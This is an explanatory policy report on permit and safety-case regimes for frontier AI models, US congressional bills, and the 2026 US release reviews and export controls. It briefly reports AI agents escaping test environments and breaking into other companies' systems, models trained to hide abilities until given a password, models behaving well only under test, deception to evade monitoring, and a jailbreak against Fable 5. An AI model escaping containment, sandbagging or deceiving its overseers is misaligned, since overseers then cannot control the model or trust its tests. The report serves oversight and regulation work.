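Their sketch of a safety case for a 2024 model first defines its scope. The model has a trillion parameters, and anyone with a free account can use it. The case allows for a year's expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. The developer has to write a new case for any changes beyond these. The objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model couldn't cause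 such an event even if it tried, because it has none of the dangerous capabilities on a list. The evidence includes test results, the experts' reasons for choosing that list, and a report from outside testers who tried to provoke dangerous behavior.

Safety cases spread through the energy, petrochemical and transport industries after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s. Critics of the older approach said companies could follow every design rule without assessing whether the whole system was safe. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases suit frontier AI for similar reasons, since nobody knows which rules would make a model safe, and developers understand their models better than regulators do.

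A reviewer assessing a safety case has to use more judgment than an inspector with a checklist, so similar developers may get different decisions. Outsiders may also be unable to check the review, because a safety case can be long, technical and partly secret. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, although most practitioners consider them effective. As a compromise, they suggest that regulators use safety cases for the newest models, learn which practices work and turn those into fixed rules for later models of similar ability.

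Safety cases have since caught on. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks, and that the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research program in 2024. But it criticizes people who work on AI safety cases for rarely treating them as a way to manage hazards over a system's whole life. That is a little unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who want developers to start the safety case when they plan a training run and keep updating it after release.

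### After approval

In Salvador's design, an approved developer must report harmful incidents and near misses, admit inspectors, and keep testing the model with the newest techniques for bringing out its abilities. It must also tell the regulator before adjusting the model to fix a safety problem, but it can usually keep the service running.

Salvador sees no need for regular renewal because new models replace old ones so quickly. By contrast, the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch in effect expires once the model has improved beyond what the case allowed for. Their rule is safer because better software from other companies can make an old model more capable even if its developer does nothing.

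If an inspection goes badly, the regulator can fine the developer or suspend or revoke the approval. The FAA used a similar power in early 2024, when it grounded Boeing 737-9 MAX aircraft until inspectors had examined them. Salvador also expects most developers to comply because they will soon need approval for another model. Competitors overtake a frontier model within about a year, so a company that faces slower approvals because it has lost the regulator's trust soon falls behind. However, the FDA has much less power over a drug once it is on the market, and a worse record of using that power, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024).

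A developer that has lost or been refused a permit will want to appeal. Buhl and colleagues mention an appeals process or regular audits of the reviewing body as possible checks on the regulator. Mark and Scher consider the constitutional risk from due-process claims negligible, but they advise regulators to state clearly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. An appeal over permission to train would be especially hard to decide because the two sides would be arguing about a forecast.

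### Before training, before internal use or before release

The later a permit comes, the better the evidence and the more that may already have gone wrong.

| Permit required before | What the regulator can examine | What it can still prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Plans, forecasts, security | Theft during training; training or early tests without proper containment | Abilities that nobody predicted |
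| Internal use | The trained model | Accidents and sabotage inside the company; use of an unsafe model for AI research | Accidents during training and during the tests themselves |
| Release | The trained model and experience from internal use | Misuse by the public; publication of dangerous weights | Earlier theft; harm from internal use |

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, which shows that testing and internal use are hard to separate. A regulator would want the results of such a test before approving internal use, so a permit for internal use would have come too late unless the regulator had already set conditions for the testing. Salvador's authorization to train covers this because it includes safety measures for early tests as well as for training.

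Salvador suggests that a government could begin with release permits and add training permits later, when models become more attractive to thieves. The events of July 2026 make that order look doubtful, because the model mainly responsible for them was an internal research model.

A permit for internal use is also the hardest to enforce. After a supervised training run, a company could copy the model and let its engineers use it without telling anyone, or show the regulator a model that hides its abilities. Researchers have shown that a developer can train a model to imitate a weaker one until someone enters a password. Volkswagen similarly sold 11 million diesel cars whose software reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. Salvador calls unapproved deployment a "deep" problem, meaning that permits can't succeed without much more work on it, and recommends protecting and rewarding whistleblowers.

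Mark and Scher separate approval to offer a model through a company's servers from approval to publish its weights. This makes sense because a regulator can revoke only server access.

### Where the comparisons with other industries fail

Aviation gives AI regulators a good sequence of steps to follow, but they lack the kind of knowledge that aviation's requirements are based on. An FAA rule requires that flight attendants have an emergency way into the cockpit in case the pilots become incapacitated. Regulators could write that rule because they understood how a flight can go wrong. AI regulators would have to list dangers that nobody has seen yet, and a model that met each requirement separately might still be unsafe if several safeguards failed together. The FAA also caps the expected number of casualties from a commercial space launch at 0.0001, but nobody can calculate such a number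 for a frontier model.

Drug regulators have an easier question to answer than AI regulators do, because a drug company claims that its product treats a particular disease. The company and the FDA agree on an end point, a measurable result such as a smaller tumor, that would prove the claim. A general-purpose model has no such specific purpose to test. The AI Now Institute concludes that FDA-style review fits specific applications much better than the models underneath them, for which financial regulation may be a better guide. It also points out that the FDA weighs benefits against harms, whereas AI policy has concentrated on harms and seldom requires proof that a system works. AI also has few equivalents of the doctors and insurers who can refuse to prescribe or pay for an approved drug they don't trust.

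The nuclear procedure is the closest match on timing. Mark and Scher note that a US reactor needs one permit for construction and another for operation, which resembles separate permits for training and using a model. They would also require accident-prevention features, as nuclear rules do, which for AI could mean keeping a model disconnected from the internet. Nuclear regulators that use safety cases often comment on early drafts, so applicants learn of problems before they build anything. But a thief can copy a model's weights and run them anywhere, which isn't possible with a reactor.

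Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, give more general reasons for doubt: the regulated product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms, and the risks may spread from one system to others. In a passage that Salvador quotes, they add that approval regulation depends on large samples and well-defined risks. The FDA has a century of data about drugs, but there are few frontier models, and each new one may differ from the last in the ways that matter most.

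### Who should judge

A government agency is the obvious choice to judge applications. It has legal powers, can protect secrets, and sees every developer's applications, so it can learn from one what to look for in the next. Its main difficulty is finding qualified staff. The FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts, but a 2020 study cited by Salvador found that only about 5% of Americans with doctorates in AI worked for the government. Salvador hopes that outside consultants and the small number of applications will make up for this. But analysts expect the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to grow quickly, so the number of applications may not stay small.

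An agency also has conflicts of interest. Industry fees made up slightly more than half of the FDA's $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety in 2024. The AI Now Institute objects less to the fees than to the requirement that the FDA regularly submit its budget to the companies that pay them, which gives those companies leverage. Congress could charge AI developers similar fees without giving them a say in the budget. A government that wants its country to lead in AI, or that uses the models itself, may approve them too readily, and that would be harder to fix.

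Independent verifiers are private bodies that a government has approved to assess developers' safety practices, and they could pay higher salaries than a government agency. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, provides for them. Buhl and colleagues describe several tasks for outside reviewers, from repeating a single test to reviewing a whole safety case. They also suggest that a third party write a "risk case", the strongest argument that the model is dangerous, which the regulator would read alongside the developer's safety case. This would counteract reviewers' tendency to look for evidence that confirms what they have just read.

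A verifier may still be less independent than it appears. It needs the developer's cooperation to study the model, and it may want consulting work from the same company later. Because there are so few frontier developers, a verifier that loses the goodwill of one could lose much of its business.

The conflict is worst when the developer chooses and pays the verifier, because it can hire the most lenient one. This matters less when a developer commissions a review to inform its own board, as Buhl and colleagues also suggest, since the company then has some reason to want the truth. For a permit, the regulator could assign the verifier and pay it from a fund that all developers pay into. The developers would still bear the cost, but none could reward a favorable report.

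### How often the judge will be wrong

Suppose that of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and 980 are safe, and that a test identifies each kind correctly 90% of the time. The regulator blocks every model that the test flags and approves the rest.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 18 | 98 | 116 | about 16% |
| Approved | 2 | 882 | 884 | about 0.2% |

Without the test, 2% of released models would be dangerous, and the test cuts that share to about a ninth. But the regulator blocks more than five safe models for every dangerous one, so a developer that has been refused can truthfully say that its model is probably safe.

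A second test would help these developers. If the regulator retested the 116 blocked models with an equally accurate test, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, it would clear about 88 of the 98 safe models. It would also clear about 2 of the 18 dangerous ones, raising the number of dangerous models approved from 2 to about 4. An appeals process involves the same trade-off. In practice the errors would probably be related, since both tests can miss an ability that nobody thought to look for.

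If "dangerous" means that a model would kill at least 1,000 people within a year, a 0.2% risk is also more than 20,000 times the limit that Buhl and colleagues use as an example, which is one in ten million. To meet that limit with the other numbers unchanged, the test could miss only about 1 dangerous model in 230,000. There are far too few frontier models to check whether a test is that accurate.

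### Whether anyone can show that a general-purpose model is safe

Many critics think that tests of general-purpose models are nowhere near 90% accurate, or that the figure is meaningless when nobody has defined "safe". The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained in July that no one knew what had made the models the White House held back for review too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. A deeper problem, according to the AI Now Institute, is that nobody knows all the ways people will use a general-purpose model. Salvador cites work by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues that found several serious flaws in tests of agents.

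One reply is that a permit can rest on a narrower claim. A developer may be unable to prove that a model is safe in general but still have good evidence that it is too weak to help build a biological weapon. Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument and thought in 2024 that it was plausibly adequate for the models of the time. They also expected it to stop working as models improved, and it has stopped working for hacking. After July 2026 OpenAI could hardly argue that the models involved are unable to break into another company's computers.

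A developer then has to argue that its safeguards will hold, or that the model won't misuse its abilities. Buhl and colleagues say there are no well-established methods for supporting either argument. Users have often found ways around safeguards, and a model may behave well only because it is being tested.

Buhl and colleagues also reply that if nobody can make an adequate safety case for a powerful model, the developer shouldn't release it. This is consistent, and the burden of proof works the same way for drugs. But it turns the permit into a ban on every model above a certain level of ability until safety research can support an adequate case. People who fear such models will welcome the ban, but others will object that it is a moratorium no legislature voted for.

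Regulators could also lower the standard. In several industries, a company has to keep a risk below a clear limit and then reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". An AI regulator could probably apply the "reasonably practicable" test today by comparing a developer's precautions with the best available, but it couldn't check the limit without the measurements that critics say don't exist. An approval based on precautions alone would show that the developer had been careful, which is worth knowing, but most people would take "approved" to mean more.

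A better option may be to approve fewer uses at a time. Buhl and colleagues suggest that, as models become more capable, a safety case may have to cover a specific application instead of general release. The reviewer then has far fewer situations to consider. This would cost developers revenue, since they earn much of their money from general-purpose models.

### Whether permits protect large companies

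Guha and colleagues, whom Salvador quotes, warn that approval regulation may concentrate AI development in large organizations. Big companies can lobby the regulator and afford the cost of the paperwork. They also apply more often, and regulators tend to approve frequent applicants faster and on less evidence. The AI Now Institute, which favors strong regulation, calls the FDA a clear example of how regulatory hurdles reduce competition. When Microsoft lobbied for AI licensing in 2023, some people asked whether it wanted scrutiny or protection from competitors.

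Salvador considers this a "shallow" problem, one that doesn't seriously threaten a permit regime. Only the largest projects would need approval, and a company that can pay for one isn't small. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, was valued at $24 billion in May 2024, about a year after it was founded. Both Salvador and Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for new companies that do struggle with the cost, and Salvador proposes funding them from the fees.

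Subsidies can cover the cost of an application, but not the lost time. While a new company waits for its first approval, its competitors keep selling the models they already have. Salvador's design adds to established companies' advantage, because the board decides how closely to supervise a project based partly on the applicant's experience. A regulator has good reason to trust companies it knows, so some of this advantage is probably unavoidable.

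The reply also depends on the threshold staying high. Salvador cites a projection that the cost of training a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 would fall from more than $150 million to $1 million by 2028, and to less than $100,000 before 2030. If such models are dangerous, the regulator will have to lower the threshold to keep covering them, and university laboratories and startups will then need permits too. Salvador suggests several tiers, with simple reporting for smaller projects and the full procedure only for the largest. That would protect small developers, but it would also let them build, without approval, models as capable as those that needed a permit a few years earlier.

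## What the bills before the US Congress would require

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to control frontier models, most of which would not require a permit. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which lapsed in January 2025, would have let the Department of Commerce forbid a model's release. Under Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Department of Energy would test models, and developers that refused to take part could not release them. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to publish reports and very large developers to also hire a government-licensed verifier. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (July 2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (September 2026) combines a ban, a pause and a permit regime.

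In the table, "who would learn more" refers to information that developers can now keep to themselves.

| Bill | Covers | Authority | Power over a model | Who would learn more | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024, lapsed) | Over 10^26 operations | Commerce | Can forbid release | Government | Up to 10 years in prison; up to $1 million a day |
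| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Over 10^26 operations | Energy | Can test it; no release unless the developer takes part | Government | At least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Over 10^26 operations, with extra duties for big companies | Commerce | Receives reports; licenses the verifiers | Government and public | Up to $1 million a day for each reporting violation |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Systems deemed capable of "catastrophic harm" | Homeland Security | Can order a shutdown | Neither, from that power alone | Shutdown |
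| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | 10^25 operations or more, and any system with a listed dangerous trait | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Must approve it; can disable it | Government | Up to 20 years in prison; forced dissolution |

### Reviews that could end in a prohibition

The 2024 bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office inside the Department of Commerce. Before releasing a model above 10^26 operations, a developer would have had to run the office's evaluation and send in the results. The office could then have opened a review, which it would have had to finish within 90 days. It could have prohibited the release if the model posed chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks that the developer had not sufficiently mitigated. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

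The office had to explain any prohibition. The developer could ask for a second review, also limited to 90 days, and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who had another 90 days to decide. Counting the five days allowed for announcing each result, a developer that lost twice and then won its appeal could wait about nine months. Competitors can overtake a frontier model in roughly a year, so a win that late might be worth little.

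Strictly speaking, this was a veto, not a permit. The office did not have to open a review, and once a developer had done the evaluation and given notice, its model stayed legal unless the office prohibited it. The bill set no waiting period, though it let the Secretary issue rules on timing. The US drug law of 1938 similarly put the burden on the government. The office also had to compare each model with what a person could do without it, so a model that only repeated information available in a good library would pass.

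Two of the bill's limits look more serious after July 2026. The bill defined "deploying" a model as giving access to someone outside the company, so the office could not have prohibited internal use of the research model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. The office also could not require the evaluation to cover risks other than the five listed, which do not include a model evading its developer's control.

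The office would still have collected a lot of information. Besides test results, it could have demanded any other materials it needed for a review. Developers would have had to report on their security and adversarial testing, owners of large data centers to report where the sites were, and sellers of chips and computing services to identify foreign customers. The office would have had to set procedures for protecting proprietary information.

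But the data center rule covered only sites with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, which takes 100,000 chips at 10^15 each. A cluster of 30,000 such chips can finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 96 days, but its owner would not have had to report it because its maximum is only 3 × 10^19 operations per second.

Developers would have disclosed nothing directly to the public. Congress would have received annual statistics on the reviews and their outcomes, which might have shown how often the office refused approval.

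### Tests that a model cannot fail

Hawley's bill of September 2025, which Richard Blumenthal cosponsored, demands more of developers but leaves less for the government to decide. Developers of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over whatever the department needs for the tests, which may include the model's code, training data and weights. The bill covers companies as soon as they take steps to start a training run. The fine is at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

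A developer may not release a model unless it meets these duties, which are to participate and to provide materials. The bill sets no standard that the model must pass, so a developer could release a model even after receiving a formal report from the department describing serious risks.

Developers have one less reason to hide bad news, since an alarming result doesn't block the product. But within 360 days of the law's enactment, the Secretary of Energy must use the results to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements to Congress. The program must also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Developers therefore still have a reason to hide alarming results, since one developer's results could lead to licensing for the whole industry or, worse for the industry, nationalization.

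The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence before it regulates, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Gathering evidence first is sensible if nobody yet knows which rules would make a model safe. Critics worry most about the recommendations. Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, criticized a similar Energy Department program in a bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, arguing that American products would fall behind those of countries without such costs and that startups would suffer most. The argument about startups is weak against the tests themselves, because few startups can afford 10^26 operations, but it is stronger against a later licensing law, which could use a lower threshold.

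Most of what the department learned would stay secret. It would offer classified testing and, where feasible, classified assessments by third parties. The bill does not require developers to publish anything. Nor does it specify how the department should protect the weights it collects, although a single agency holding several companies' best models would be an obvious target for theft. Hawley's bill went to the Senate commerce committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no action since.

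### Public reports and licensed verifiers

Of the five bills, only the FRONTIER Act would clearly give the public more information. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is its sponsor. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, hosts the text on her website.

Any developer with a model above 10^26 operations must publish a report on it and report serious incidents, and the duties increase for "large" and "very large" developers. A developer is "large" if, over the past three years, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A company must meet both thresholds, so a startup without revenue is neither "large" nor "very large", however much it spends.

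The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security who could adjust these thresholds, though the adjustment provision covers only increases. This protects small developers from a regulator who wants to regulate more widely. It also means that, as algorithms improve, models as dangerous as those the bill first covered could fall outside it without anyone deciding to exempt them.

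Starting a year after the bill becomes law, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a permit requirement, but the developer complies by filing the statement and paying a fee. The statement covers the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, and nothing about the model. The penalty is $10,000 a day, so a company that ignored the rule for a year would owe $3.65 million, a small sum for one that has spent at least $1 billion.

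In its public reports, the developer must describe, for each new or substantially changed model, how it assessed catastrophic risk, what it found and how far it used outside testers. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evading control. The developer may not knowingly mislead readers about its assessment.

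Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and follow it. Every year, an outside auditor with no financial interest in the company would check whether the company has followed the framework, and the company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days.

In what it publishes, a developer may redact trade secrets, security details and anything that could endanger the public, but it must describe and justify each redaction and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The government therefore still sees an embarrassing result that a developer withholds from the public as a trade secret.

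Some information goes only to the government. Large developers must send a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another agreed schedule. Developers of any size must report a critical safety incident, such as stolen weights or loss of control over a model, within 72 hours. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell law enforcement within 24 hours. State attorneys general can also sign up to receive these reports. Congress and the president get anonymized totals once a year, starting no later than January 2028.

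The 72-hour rule would probably have changed little in July 2026, because OpenAI told the public two days after it noticed suspicious activity. The quarterly summaries might have mattered more, since OpenAI would have had to tell an official about the risks of its internal models before one of them escaped.

The bill also treats a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring as an incident, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It exempts tests designed to bring out such behavior. Without that exemption, a developer that tested thoroughly for deception would have more to report than one that did little testing.

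Very large developers must also hire an independent verifier licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier assesses whether the company's safeguards are adequate for both internal use and release, and gets access to staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, it sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't delay or withhold an unfavorable one.

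The developer still chooses its verifier, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's license if models it has approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer ignored its advice. A verifier that doesn't report a problem in order to please one client therefore risks losing all its clients. But this deters leniency only when failures are discovered. A model with poor safeguards may cause no visible harm for years, and a lenient verifier keeps its license in the meantime.

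The verifier judges safeguards by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is similar to how the FDA evaluates drugs. For a frontier model, though, both the benefits and the risk are guesses, and a company that expects its model to cure major diseases can justify a great deal of risk.

A developer may publish its report on the day it releases the model. Supporters of permits will object that this leaves officials no time to read the report before the release, while opponents will like that it causes no delay.

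### Shutdown orders

Lawmakers of both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, citing OpenAI's accident. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, the Department of Homeland Security could order the shutdown of AI systems deemed capable of "catastrophic harm". This approach appeals because the government could act against the rare dangerous system without making every other developer wait.

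The July accident is an awkward example for the bill, however, because OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only days after the break-in was over, and the department could not have ordered a shutdown before anyone knew whose agents they were. To be useful, a shutdown power needs a reporting duty like the one in the FRONTIER Act. Without one, the power gives developers a reason to disclose less, because a frank description of what a model can do might lead to a shutdown order. A shutdown power also would not help with a model whose weights are already public.

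Anthropic's October 2026 draft bill would leave the decision to halt a model to the courts, which could do so only on narrow grounds. Having judges decide would protect developers from careless or hostile officials better than letting a department act alone. It would probably also be slower, and the government would need evidence that stands up in court. In November, Dario Amodei asked Congress for what sounds like a broader power to block models.

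### A ban, a pause and a permit regime

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act reached the Senate as S. 5493 on September 23, 2026 and the House as H.R. 10538 a day later, as The Standard reports. Its three parts apply to different systems.

The first part of the bill would permanently ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders and Casar dated early September, defined this as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models in use today arguably meet that description. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they instead described superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also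 cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

The bill also bans "precursors", so the narrower definition matters less than it seems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) quotes the clause, which defines a precursor characteristic as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the ability to hack into computers, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans and modify its own functions. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows one or more of these characteristics, even if it is used only inside the company.

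Reason argues that this would outlaw the leading developers' current models, and the wording makes that hard to dispute. The sponsors themselves warned in a press release that existing models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, and weaker ones may indeed remain legal.

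The clause could also discourage disclosure. METR based its estimate on internal data that Anthropic chose to share. If the ban were law, the same data would be evidence that Anthropic possessed an illegal system, and the company's lawyers would be very unlikely to let Anthropic share it.

The second part, the pause, covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a figure that the new secretary of artificial intelligence would adjust every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or release one that was not already public. As The Standard describes the rule, it has no obvious exception for changes that make a model safer, so a developer that found a flaw in a released model might have to withdraw the model instead of fixing it. The pause has no end date, so a president who disliked the new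 department and left it unstaffed would prolong the pause.

Under the permit regime that follows, companies would file plans with the department before developing an advanced system and would need its final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Tom's Guide adds that developing a covered system would also require authorization, and that the department could inspect models before release and order dangerous ones modified, disconnected from the internet or disabled. Of the five bills, this one is closest to the aviation-style procedure with separate approvals for training and release. It leaves the hardest question, what an applicant has to prove, to the department's rules.

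Senator Sanders's bill has the harshest penalties of any of the bills. Company decision-makers, and individuals acting on their own, could get up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations, and others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. A company could lose its assets and face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that permanently dissolves it. Reason objects that people who never meant to break the law should not go to prison. In criminal law, recklessness usually means ignoring a risk one knows about, so a worrying internal test result could help prosecutors, and a manager might prefer not to receive it.

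Under this bill, the department would see developers' plans before training and monitor models throughout their life cycle, but the sponsors' summary mentions no duty to disclose anything to the public.

Sanders and Casar base their case largely on the AI companies' conduct. Sanders' office said developers had promised to pause if their technology became too hard to operate safely, yet they continue to build more powerful models. The sponsors also cite incidents other than the Hugging Face break-in. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got out of test environments and into other organizations' systems, and that a Meta model hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a test. Casar told reporters that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. Some employees of AI companies have endorsed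 the bill.

These incidents are good evidence that developers need outside supervision, but weaker evidence for a ban that starts before any supervisor has examined a model, because better containment during tests might have prevented several of them.

Opponents raise different objections. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* doubts that Washington can do the job and cites the Postal Service's $9 billion loss in fiscal 2025, though it admits that the comparison proves little. Its concern about politicization is stronger, because a cabinet secretary who serves at the president's pleasure would decide which companies could sell their main product. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek an agreement but would not delay the American pause until there was one. Even the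 Alliance for Secure AI, which praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously, wanted "a more measured approach".

### The new Congress in January 2027

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill it hasn't passed lapses. The 2024 bill lapsed this way after its sponsors introduced it on December 19, 2024, 15 days before the end of that Congress. Sponsors can reintroduce lapsed bills, but the bills get new numbers and the committees start over.

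Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, as Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, so they will choose the new committee chairs, who decide which bills get a hearing. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the ban's original sponsors, wants Democrats to put a pause, industry regulation and a ban on superintelligence at the top of their agenda "on day 1".

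Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, seems willing to start with a narrower bill. In an interview released on November 11, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. Asked how it would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but Reason notes that the act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. A narrow bill would need to define it. A definition that covered every AI system that helps with AI research would ban ordinary coding assistants, while one that covered only research without human involvement would let a company comply by keeping one engineer involved.

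Neither Casar nor Ansari decides what reaches the House floor. Voters passed about 33 of roughly 45 local measures on data centers, according to Landes, but mainly because of concerns about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so the election result is a weak mandate for a ban.

President Trump is the larger obstacle. He spoke at the United Nations in September against what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release. Democrats can't reach the two-thirds of both chambers needed to override a veto without many Republicans, so the bills that already have Republican sponsors have an advantage. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up pending AI oversight bills, citing the agents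 that had escaped from controlled environments.

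## Release reviews now operating in the United States and China

In June 2026, without a new law from Congress, the US government began to decide when some frontier models could be released to the public. It calls the process voluntary and has published very few of the rules. China has reviewed chatbots and similar services before launch since 2023. Its rules are public and binding, but they mostly cover political and other forbidden content. In both countries, officials learn information about models that developers would otherwise keep private, and the officials share little of it.

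### The order of June 2

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model but withheld it from the public because it was so good at hacking. The blog post *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) traces the administration's change in policy to that announcement.

The government already had some access to new models. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreed to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology examine their major models before and after release. On May 5 the institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the earlier agreements gave the public no information about the tests.

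Trump called off the signing of a first version of the order in May. That draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. The final version allows 30 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days,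 and help choose the "trusted partners" who then get early access. The order mentions these partners mainly as a way to protect critical infrastructure, since a hospital or bank could use the model to find its own weaknesses before attackers do.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer gives the model to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

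The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the disclaimer limits only what that section authorizes. Another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and the Department of Commerce used one of those powers ten days later.

### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

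On June 9, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners who defend computer systems.

On June 12, Anthropic received a government directive to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Export controls normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, but they can also cover foreigners inside the United States. According to War on the Rocks, the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license to provide the models to any "foreign person" worldwide. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

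The reason for the directive was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found one for Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive gave no detailed explanation of the government's concern. Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that no frontier developer could release anything under that standard.

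Anthropic later tested the jailbreak on other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable ones found the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are accurate, the shutdown kept very little from attackers. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that result, but the government has published no evidence against it.

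Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department eased the controls on June 26 with a letter allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. In over 99% of cases, it stops the technique Amazon found, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong.

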